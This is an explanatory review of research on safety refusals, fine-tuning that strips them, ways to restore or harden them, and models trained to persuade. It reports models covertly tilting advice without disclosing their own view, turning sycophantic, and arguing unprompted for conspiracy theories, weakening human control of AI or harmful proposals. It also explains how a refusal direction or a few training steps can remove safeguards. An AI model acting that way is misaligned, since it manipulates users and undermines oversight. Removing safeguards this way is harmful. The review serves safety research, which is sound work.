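One well-chosen direction is often enough to switch safety refusals on or off in open models, and that part of the original claim still stands. But other directions can do the same, the direction probably isn't the model's assessment of harm, and it doesn't govern every kind of refusal. Most of these revisions come from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest model in the original study. Outside researchers also usually can't run such experiments on closed models such as Claude or GPT, because they have no access to the activations.

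### Looking for a persuasion direction

Models' activations contain information about persuasion. Jaipersaud and colleagues trained probes to estimate whether a listener had been persuaded and to identify whether a speaker was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. But a probe can pick up information that has no effect on what the model writes, so researchers have to change the activations to show an effect.

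Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, steered the internal activations of Qwen2.5 7B. They adapted the test by Kowal and colleagues, in which a simulated user doubts a claim, but removed the instruction to persuade. They counted how often the model tried to persuade the user anyway. Without steering, it did so for 91% of uncontroversial facts, about a quarter of conspiracy theories and none of the plainly harmful proposals, such as kidnapping someone.

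The researchers steered the model with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, in this case evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The model displayed the traits but didn't consistently try to persuade more often. The vector for making things up raised the rate of persuasion attempts on conspiracy theories from 24% to 28%, but on several other topics the steered models tried slightly less often than before. No steered model argued for the plainly harmful proposals. Fine-tuning did raise the attempt rate.

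They also built a vector from persuasion itself, using 36 pairs of replies from the original test. In each pair, one reply attempted persuasion and the other didn't. This vector did no better, though it should have suited the task best. One possible reason is that the original test instructs models to persuade, so many of the replies without an attempt were probably refusals. The vector may therefore have captured the difference between complying and refusing, which matters little when nobody has asked the model to persuade.

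Other explanations are possible. Thirty-six pairs may be too few to detect an effect, and Chang and colleagues tested only one fairly small model. Their score also ignored attempts to argue against a claim, so a steered model that became more argumentative in both directions might have shown no increase. The result is evidence against an easy way to switch on unprompted persuasion, but it doesn't rule one out.

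Manipulation appears easy to steer in a broader comparison, but the reported score is an average over several behaviors. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, from talking like a pirate to manipulation. A second model rated how strongly each reply showed the behavior, on a scale from 0 to 100. Manipulation was grouped with deception, sycophancy, narcissism and other "misalignment" behaviors. This group averaged 71.3 with steering and 69.4 when the model was simply told to behave that way.

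The group average doesn't show how well manipulation alone responds to steering, particularly since the biggest gains came from other behaviors in the group, such as making things up. Steering also produced much less coherent and relevant answers than prompting did. Across all 50 behaviors, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. Bas and Novak warn that the rating model may give caricatures high scores, so a crudely steered model could score highly for manipulation while rambling too much to persuade anyone.

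### Pushing against a model's own opinions

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) studied a behavior closer to everyday manipulation, in which a model quietly tilts its advice. They asked six recent models 220 questions that have no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt and whether a small team should keep its code in one place or several. In separate conversations, they made each model choose a side. They call this choice the model's position and say it need not be a belief.

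When asked to argue for a given side, all six models made either case at close to full strength, with almost no trace of the side they had chosen. But when a user who was leaning one way asked for help thinking a question through, 46% of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly if the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% if the user leaned toward it. Of the replies that criticized the user's position, 85% did not mention that the model had a view of its own.

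For example, Claude Sonnet 5 had chosen to keep a small team's code in one place. It offered to "pressure-test" each user's preference, but it told the user who favored several places that this preference deserved more scrutiny, and told the other where the case for one place was strong. Sonnet disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, compared with 1% for Grok 4.6.

Someone who asks for help thinking something through doesn't expect a one-sided case, so a hidden tilt resembles the selective honesty that Breakey counts as manipulation. But criticism can be deserved. One question was whether to stand in the aisle while a plane is still taxiing, and a user inclined to do so may benefit from hearing mostly objections. The study measured the tilt and whether the model disclosed it, but not whether each criticism was fair.

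Pradhan and colleagues could examine activations in the three open models, where probes detected the model's own side even when its reply didn't reveal it. Ministral 14B's replies followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, but a probe still identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

The researchers then computed the difference between a model's average activations when it agreed with a request and when it disagreed, and pushed its activations along that difference, against the model's own side. On a scale from −4 to +4, where positive numbers favor the model's side, Qwen3.8-27B's average reply moved from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's replies also reversed. A push half as strong produced a smaller change in the same direction, and an equally strong push in a random direction had no comparable effect. The full push garbled about half of Ministral's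 replies, but the half-strength push left 96% of them usable.

But deleting the direction left the replies unchanged. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the model encodes its position in more than one place, so removing one copy has little effect. A push can also change the component much more than a deletion does. In the two-number example, deletion takes the harmful request's component from 7 to 0. Their full push was three times the gap between the two averages, which would take the component from 7 to −8, well beyond the average for either kind of request. The experiment therefore shows that pushing along this direction can control the tilt, but not that the tilt depends on the direction. For refusal, deletion alone was enough to change the model's behavior.

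The push had much less effect when the researchers asked the models to argue for a side. The models still argued at nearly full strength, though the trace of Qwen's own position rose from 0.03 to 0.50. This is some evidence that a model's tendency to tilt advice can change while its ability to argue stays the same. Other models scored how strongly each reply supported a side, so the scores don't show whether the arguments would have persuaded people equally well.

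Reducing the model's tilt toward its own opinion also didn't produce balanced advice. When the researchers changed the activations only in conversations about moral questions where the user disagreed with the model, the replies moved toward the user's view. That is closer to sycophancy, and someone with a bad plan would hear fewer objections to it.

### From refusing to not manipulating

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, treats steering, or changing activations along a direction, as a way to test whether a probe has found something that affects behavior. If steering consistently changes the behavior, that is evidence of a causal influence, though its strength depends on the intervention. A large push may force a behavior by a route the model doesn't normally use, and deleting a direction may fail to change the behavior because the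 same information exists elsewhere. Both adding and deleting a direction change safety refusal. The tilt in advice changes only with pushing, and neither persona vectors nor a vector built from persuasive replies has so far reliably changed unprompted persuasion.

The refusal direction probably matters when someone asks for a manipulative letter. A model without it may write the letter, much as Llama-3 wrote the defamatory article. But the direction is unlikely to be what keeps ordinary advice honest. Researchers find it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and a question about combining debts is harmless whether the answer is honest or manipulative. Wollschläger and colleagues' definition of a refusal direction also requires that deleting it preserve normal behavior on harmless requests. If a direction fully meets that requirement, deleting it won't change honest loan advice,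 so the advice can't depend on it.

The harmfulness direction has a similar limitation. Zhao and colleagues measure it at the end of the user's request, but in ordinary advice the manipulation is in the model's reply. *HARC* (2026), which uses both the harmfulness and refusal directions to strengthen safety training, also measures them at tokens within the reply. This could make it possible to detect harm as the model writes it. The method is designed to resist manipulative prompts, not changes to the model's weights.

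No published study seems to have directly tested whether changing an assistant's activations removes its restraint from manipulation. To do so, researchers would compute a direction from the difference in activations between honest and manipulative answers to the same innocent questions. They would then delete that direction from an ordinary assistant and check whether its advice became manipulative. They would also have to measure whether its arguments still persuaded people.

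A model may have no single direction for manipulation. A false deadline, an appeal to guilt and an omitted fee all count as manipulation, but the model could represent them differently. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. Even refusing on instruction, which sounds simple, was too complex for Wang and colleagues to control with five directions.

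## How fine-tuning erodes safety training, and attempts to make it last

Unlike steering, which changes a model only while someone is altering its activations, fine-tuning has lasting effects. It can also weaken a model's refusals without anyone intending it, for example when a school fine-tunes a model on worked algebra problems to make a tutor.

### Losing safety by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, covering 11 uses that the two companies prohibit, and used GPT-4 to score the replies for harm. Both models had become less safe. Training on harmful examples did more damage, and a handful of them was enough to remove most of the safety training.

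The researchers suggested two reasons. A network that learns something new can lose what it learned earlier, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Training that rewards helpful answers may also work against training to withhold some of them.

Those two models are now outdated, but newer ones have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples, and its rate of compliance with the same 330 harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much more capable model from 2025, was also affected. Its rate of harmful compliance rose from zero to 12.4% after Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned it to write database queries.

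How much safety a model loses depends heavily on the task and the method. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. By their measure, the model complied with 1.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 7.6% after training on math problems, 18.5% after database queries and 30.9% after chat summaries. Even the highest of these rates is far below the 75.4% that Guo and colleagues found for the same model.

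One likely reason is that the training by Guo and colleagues damaged the model's general abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing. It may also have lost some of its persuasive skill. But Qwen's refusals also collapsed, even though it lost less than a tenth of its advantage, so general damage can't be the whole explanation.

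Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. After 100 examples, Llama complied with 2.4% of harmful requests, fewer than before. After 5,000 examples, the rate was 44.8%. A business may therefore notice no loss of safety after light fine-tuning, but may lose most of it if it trains the same model harder or longer.

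### How fast deliberate training works

Deliberately removing a model's refusals takes very little training. Each training step adjusts the model's weights slightly, based on a batch of examples. The 2024 paper on shallow safety alignment, also led by Qi, measured how often Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with harmful requests during its first few steps of training on harmful examples. The rate rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

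After only four steps, the assistant complied with more requests than its base model, which had complied with 68.6%. It may have learned to comply from the harmful examples, or it may have lost its refusals while keeping its earlier training to follow instructions. Either way, it was more useful than the base model to someone with a harmful request.

Fine-tuning on narrow material can weaken a model's safety training broadly. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that further training on a single request, for a fake news article, made 15 open models less safe. In the detailed results for one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, safety weakened in every category of harm tested.

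### Three explanations for the loss

Fine-tuning erodes a model's refusals much faster than its grammar or arithmetic. Researchers have proposed several explanations, with different implications for which models are most at risk and what would protect them.

#### Reversion toward pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fragility to the small size of post-training datasets. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, by giving likely words short codes, so Ji and colleagues treat a model as a program that compresses all its training data together. Because the model's capacity is limited, it compresses the data best overall by favoring the largest dataset.

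Ji and colleagues prove that when someone adds a small new dataset, the model's compression of each older dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If a model's pretraining text were 10,000 times as large as its safety data, fine-tuning would disturb its safety behavior about 10,000 times as much as it disturbs what the model learned in pretraining. They compare this to pulling on a stiff spring and a weak spring joined end to end, where the weak one does nearly all the stretching. The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which they list as its main limitation.

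On this account, a fine-tuned model should move quickly back toward its pretrained behavior, then slow down as it gets close. To test this, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on a larger number of safe replies started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

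If that trend continued, the largest models would be the most fragile, but the size comparison only went up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The second round of training used unsafe replies, so the models were learning new behavior and may also have been returning to old behavior.

Results from Guo and colleagues don't clearly support the prediction that more safety training leads to a bigger fall in safety. They gave some copies of Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training before fine-tuning them on the 100 harmless examples. Afterward, the ordinary model complied with 75.4% of harmful requests, the copy given 256 extra safety examples complied with 85.7%, and the copy given about 10,000 complied with 59.6%.

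#### A path that bends toward safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, examine why harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Safety seems to depend on only a few directions in the space of the model's weights, which has billions of dimensions. These are directions of change in the weights, not the activation directions that researchers use for steering. If a model with 7 billion weights had 20 such directions, a random change to the weights would have, on average, 20 divided by 7 billion, or about three billionths, of its squared length along them. On this reasoning, harmless fine-tuning should almost never affect safety.

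Their answer is that training doesn't move in a random direction or even a straight line. They set out three conditions under which it will damage safety:

- Safety depends mainly on a few directions, along which small changes matter a great deal.
- The fine-tuning task at first pushes the weights almost entirely in other directions.
- As the weights change, the push turns toward the sensitive directions.

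A driver who sets off parallel to a cliff will still go over the edge if the road bends toward it.

The mathematics follows from these conditions. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning task, so that training moves the weights in the direction −g, and let H describe how g changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t·g + (t²/2)·H·g.

Under the second condition, the first term contributes almost nothing along the sensitive directions. If H·g has a component of size a along them, the second term moves the weights a distance s = a·t²/2 in those directions. The damage to safety, measured as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' replies to safety-related prompts, is about ½·λ·s², where λ is the curvature, or how sharply the damage increases with distance. Substituting for s gives

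damage = λ·a²·t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16. If λ is 8 and a is 1, the damage is 0.0001 at time 0.1, 0.0016 at time 0.2, and 0.0256 at time 0.4. Safety would seem stable for a while and then appear to fail suddenly.

This fourth-power law applies only early in training, and not to harmful examples, which push the weights toward the sensitive directions from the start. For harmful examples, the theory predicts damage that grows with the square of time, so doubling the time would multiply the damage by 4. In the Llama-2 curve, the increase in harmful compliance was 3.6 times as large after four steps as after two. That is closer to 4 than to the 16 a fourth-power law would give, but the test is weak because the theory concerns KL divergence and a compliance rate has to level off before 100%.

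In their main experiments, Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory. They confirmed that safety is concentrated in a few directions in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They also calculated how far each fine-tuning run had moved the weights along those directions. When they fine-tuned all the weights, this overlap was generally higher for harmful and bad-advice datasets than for harmless ones, but when they used LoRA, it didn't reliably predict harm.

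Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety as "structurally inevitable" when their conditions hold, but those conditions may not always hold. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.2 scored 1.11 before LoRA training on math problems and 1.10 afterward. But full fine-tuning on the same problems raised Qwen3's score from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.98 it reached after training on harmful examples. The theory offers an explanation of why harmless training can do damage, but nobody can yet use it to predict how much damage a particular job will do.

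#### A broken link between recognition and refusal

Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. They call the link between recognition and refusal "routing". If they are right, signs of refusal should survive inside a model that has stopped refusing, and a few examples should be enough to repair the routing.

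To look for those signs, they converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words. In the original model, refusal words overtook compliance words in the late layers. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model's harmfulness signal largely survives fine-tuning that teaches the model to accept harmful requests.

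Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the reply begins. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. A high figure is expected because the final layer's output leads directly to the next-token probabilities, so copying it comes close to copying the answer. The smaller effects from copying earlier layers are better evidence that the important change happens late in the model.

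They also tested a rival explanation, that a few unusual examples in harmless data conflict with safety training and cause the damage. When they trained the ordinary Llama model on the 100 examples that conflicted least, it still complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. Selecting data carefully can therefore reduce the damage but doesn't prevent it.

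These three explanations are partly compatible. Ji and colleagues explain how easily a model loses behavior learned from little data, while Springer and colleagues describe the path training takes through the weights. Guo and colleagues identify the part of the model that changes, and they too find that safety depends on relatively few directions in the weights. The explanations suggest different protections. If dataset size is the main cause, developers need to include safety in pretraining. If the training path bends, they need methods that track the sensitive directions throughout training, because avoiding them at the start isn't enough. If fine-tuning breaks the routing, they can protect or repair the late layers, although Guo and colleagues tested this only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

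### Restoring safety with one example

Refusals can return as easily as they disappear. Zhang and colleagues presented a method at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, that repairs a fine-tuned model by training it briefly on a single harmful request paired with a refusal. They first fine-tuned three open models on 100 harmful examples, then applied the repair. The rates of harmful compliance were:

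| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair brought each model's harmful compliance back to its starting level or slightly below. For Mistral, this still meant complying with about one harmful request in six. The method also worked after training on 1,000 harmful examples, and it took a minute or two of computing time for the smaller models. Skills the models had gained from fine-tuning survived almost unchanged. GPT-4.1 also returned to its starting level, which was zero, but the repair used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't accept fewer.

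An algorithm chose the single example from 256 candidates, searching for one that would restore the original refusals without disturbing the new skill. But most other examples worked fairly well too. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, where harmful fine-tuning had raised compliance with harmful requests to 95.2%, a refusal to help with political campaigning reduced it to 5.8% across all kinds of harm. The least effective example, a refusal to write malware, reduced it to 16.4%. The effect of a single refusal can therefore extend to unrelated topics, as did the loss of safety from training on a single request for fake news.

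To explain this, Zhang and colleagues examined how training on different refusals changes the weights. They found that the changes overlap heavily and are concentrated in a few directions, so training on one well-chosen refusal has nearly the same effect as training on the whole set. Guo and colleagues found that repair after harmless fine-tuning also takes few examples. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

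Zhang and colleagues checked that the repaired models still did well on exams and everyday tasks. But a model could do well on these and still refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous, which is a common side effect of safety training.

### What cheap loss and cheap repair imply

These results suggest that neither safety training nor harmful fine-tuning erases much. A few steps of fine-tuning brought back a model's harmful answers, and after harmful fine-tuning, one example restored refusals across many topics. Neither recovery could have been so extensive if the earlier training had deleted the ability it suppressed. Both ways of responding remain in the model, and a small change to the weights determines which one it uses.

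It is less clear that the surviving ability to refuse comes from safety training. Guo and colleagues found that starting a fine-tuned model's reply with a refusal phrase reduced harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They take this as evidence that the model's safety-related knowledge is intact. But refusal phrases also worked on the Llama-2 base model, which never had safety training. A better test would apply the one-example repair to a base model, or to an assistant trained to follow instructions but never to refuse. If such a model needed many more examples to start refusing, something from the original safety training must have survived in the repaired models.

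The ease of repair also weakens one argument for calling restraint superficial. If refusal isn't really a property of the model because it is easy to remove, then neither is compliance, which is also easy to remove. These experiments show that the behavior is easy to change in both directions, but they don't show that a model has a true, unrestrained character underneath.

Whoever controls a model's weights chooses whether to remove its safety training or restore it. A company that sells a fine-tuning service can repair every customer's model before releasing it, at almost no cost, which would fix most accidental losses. But someone who downloads published weights in order to remove the safeguards won't run the repair.

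The repair also depends on the behavior being easy to demonstrate. Refusals are short and look much the same whatever the request, which helps explain how one example can replace hundreds. Honest advice has no such standard form. An example in which a model mentions the fee on a loan might teach it to mention fees, but there is no obvious reason why that would stop it from flattering users or inventing deadlines. If fine-tuning eroded a model's honesty in ordinary advice, repairing it might take far more than one example.

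### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can't repair a model once someone else has downloaded it, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. One approach is to add these safeguards during post-training. In latent adversarial training, for example, developers disturb a model's activations to provoke unwanted behavior, then train the model to behave well anyway. In circuit breaking, they train the model so that harmful material produces activations that point in a very different direction from usual, which disrupts the processing needed for a harmful answer.

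These methods worked poorly up to mid-2025. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier tests and concluded that fine-tuning could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. One elaborate method, TAR, struggled to resist fine-tuning and also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training, as a way to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons. The method had little effect on the model's general abilities, but it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, without trying to recover the knowledge. This suggests that the safeguard offers little protection even against being removed by accident.

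### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* mainly proposes preventing the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. In one version, a classifier also checked some of the flagged documents and restored those that seemed harmless. The stricter filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents in the main pretraining data, and the filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

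The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods had withstood. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much training in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They suggest that getting good data would be harder, since the material they used for testing came from a project that cost over $200,000. The models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and information in the prompt.

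Filtering training data seems much less effective for propensities than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt through fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. Other researchers had found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of bad behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents. Toxicity and willingness to help with harm don't depend on precise facts, so a model can acquire them without the documents that the filter removes.

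Filtering looks poorly suited to manipulation, because restraint is a propensity and the skill of manipulating isn't confined to a few specialized documents. A model also needs to understand manipulation for legitimate work, such as warning a user that a seller's deadline is probably fake.

*Beyond Safe Data* illustrates this problem with a small invented world of drugs and health outcomes. Models could learn that a drug caused heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but had to refuse requests to name a drug that would cause it. The researchers removed every training example that went from a harmful outcome to the drug that caused it. After harmless fine-tuning, the filtered model still gave dangerous answers 43.2% of the time, because it could work them out from the facts about side effects. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes nearly eliminated those answers,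 but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

### Building safety checks into pretraining

*Beyond Safe Data* proposes teaching the model to monitor itself throughout pretraining instead of removing more text. The researchers divided the pretraining documents into short passages and used a classifier to label each one safe or unsafe. They inserted these labels, which they call safety reflections, into the text, with a stop signal after each unsafe one. The model therefore learned to judge what it had just written while learning to write, and post-training continued to teach this.

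This method targets a propensity, since the model should stop itself from producing harmful text even if it still knows how. In the invented medical world, it reduced dangerous answers after fine-tuning to 2.2% while keeping accuracy on safe questions at 75.0%. The researchers also trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on real text and report that it kept its general abilities.

They then fine-tuned this larger model for several passes on either math problems or harmful examples. Its rate of harmful compliance was 0% after the math problems and 7% after the harmful examples. A conventionally trained model and a model pretrained on filtered and rewritten data both exceeded 75% after harmful fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning quickly erased the habit when the researchers added reflections only in post-training, but the habit lasted longer when they added them in pretraining too. This is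 some of the most direct evidence that a propensity can be harder to remove when a model learns it early.

But the low rates depended on the developer controlling both the fine-tuning and the software that runs the model. The developer mixed a few of its own training examples into the user's data, and the software started each reply with a marker that prompted a safety check. Without both measures, harmful compliance rose to 20.75% after training on the math problems and 79.5% after training on the harmful examples. The method could therefore protect a company's fine-tuning service, but it did little to stop people from deliberately retraining published weights.

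Reflection might suit manipulation better than filtering, because the model can keep its knowledge of persuasion and learn to check how it uses that knowledge. But the check would need to recognize manipulation, which often can't be done from the words alone. To judge "This rate ends on Friday", a classifier would need information about when the rate really ends.

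## What happens when models are trained to persuade

A charity may fine-tune a model on successful appeals to build a better fundraising assistant, and a shop may reward one for making sales, without either trying to remove a safeguard. Some companies already train models to hold people's attention. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a model that its developers optimized for social engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and reports that engagement grew over the nine months after launch.

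Fine-tuning on harmless material can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Training a model to persuade might also weaken its restraint from manipulation, or it might only make the model better at arguing when asked to. Few studies of such training have measured both effects.

### Gains in skill

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position in a conversation of two to ten turns. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after. A model's effect was the difference in final agreement between the people it had talked to and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

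Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. Model size mattered less. The researchers estimate that a model trained with ten times the computing power would be about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training for persuasion. First, they fine-tuned Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. Second, they trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

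Selecting among drafts added 2.3 points to the Llama models' persuasive effect, while imitation added 0.3, too little to distinguish from zero. Selection raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that had already been through a large company's post-training gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for selection to make much difference.

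Selection doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the drafts, so the model keeps its trained restraint. But the software may send the least restrained of a dozen drafts if that one looks the most persuasive. An operator could therefore make a system more manipulative without removing the model's restraint.

### Dense information and lost accuracy

The most effective prompt instructed models to focus on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

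Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions tested. They suggest that models persuade well because they can find relevant information almost instantly. In an argument about rail fares, for example, a model can answer every objection with a new statistic, which a person may not know enough to do.

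This evidence is mostly correlational, since a prompt that asks for facts may also change other things about a reply. The number of claims could also explain only a small part of the Llama models' gain. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each comes to about 0.35 of the 2.3 points they gained.

More persuasive models were usually less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were mostly accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Selection lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Imitation raised it by 4.9 points but barely affected persuasion.

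The false claims seem to be a byproduct of making so many claims. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. That is somewhat reassuring, but a listener who hears 20 claims and believes them all still ends up with several false beliefs, whether or not the false claims helped persuade them.

### When imitation did help

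In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) got a different result for imitation. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B in stages and had 835 adults in the United States read short texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. Each participant read texts from one source: the model at one stage of training, GPT-4 or a neutral writer.

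The starting model already had its refusal direction removed, yet it still refused when the researchers told it to write persuasively. It stopped refusing only after they trained it on conspiracy material. This further suggests that a single direction doesn't control every refusal, and that a request to persuade can itself trigger one.

Training on persuasive arguments then raised the average change in attitude from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The gain was greatest among people who initially agreed least with the position. A final stage of training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing.

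The two studies' results may differ because they started with different models. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models that could already hold a good conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues began with one that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so it had more room to improve. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't try persuasion training without the conspiracy stage, so some of the gain could be recovery from that stage. Their GPT-4 texts moved people no more than the neutral text did, which is surprising because single messages from GPT-4o moved people by about 7 points in the larger study.

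Both studies measured how well models persuade when instructed to, so they can't show whether the same training makes a model start persuading people on its own.

### Persuading when nobody asked

Chang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B, the model in which steering had not reliably increased unprompted attempts to persuade. They took arguments on mild topics from the public collection that Dalmiere and colleagues used and discarded 280 deceptive ones, which left 1,014 truthful arguments for harmless positions to train on. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on replies from an "evil" character.

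They then repeated their test of unprompted persuasion on simulated users. The attempt rates in the first reply were:

| Type of claim | Before | After truthful arguments | After "evil" replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful proposals | 0% | 4% | 82% |

Training on truthful arguments also raised the rate for harmless opinions from 59% to 72%, while the rate for controversial topics stayed almost unchanged at 77%. The original model had usually described both sides. When asked about fresh and bottled juice, for example, it listed different advantages of each, while the fine-tuned model argued firmly that fresh juice was better.

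The "evil" copy was trained on openly harmful replies, so its 82% is not very surprising. But its attempts to argue for well-established facts fell from 91% to 6%, so it now argued mainly for false and harmful claims rather than simply arguing more.

The result for truthful arguments is more relevant to a charity or a shop, but the evidence is weakest for its most alarming part, the 4% figure. The test has 600 claims in six categories, so if the categories are equal in size, 4% is four conversations. The study tested one small model, with one random seed and a language model as the judge, so another run might well produce none. The 36-point rise on conspiracy theories is much too large to be explained by a few odd replies, though it still needs repeating on other models.

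It is also unclear whether the model learned to promote claims or to contradict its user, because every simulated user doubted the claim and both behaviors would score the same. In one test conversation, a user condemned kidnapping and torture. The fine-tuned model called this view "deeply troubling" and argued that such measures might sometimes be necessary. Truthful arguments about mild topics seem unlikely to teach a model to favor kidnapping, but they could teach it to take a side and defend it.

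### Losing the habit of declining

Persuasion training can also make a model easier to persuade. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) set up 1,049 games among 15 AI agents. In each game, one agent held an imaginary $100 and had instructions to keep as much as possible. The other asked for a donation to a good cause, without using threats or deception.

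Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive conversations about topics such as charity, health and education. The assistant in these conversations was always the persuader, so it almost never declined a request. In games where the model held the money, the fine-tuned version gave away 83.5% of it on average, compared with 12.4% for the original. The fine-tuned version won 14.3% of games in that role, down from 90.0% for the original.

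Most of the damage was visible in the first reply, where the original model conceded something in 14% of games and the fine-tuned model in 71%. The average first gift rose from $4.71 to $29.78. Refusals of harmful requests similarly depend on how a reply opens, although here it was the first turn of the conversation that mattered.

The training seems to have done little for the model's own persuasive skill. When the trained model asked for money, it collected 19.8% of the other agent's funds on average. The original averaged 9.1%, but technical failures ended half of its games in that role before it could collect anything, so it must have averaged about 18% in the games that worked. A company that used this training to build a better fundraiser would have ended up with a model that was barely more persuasive and could no longer say no.

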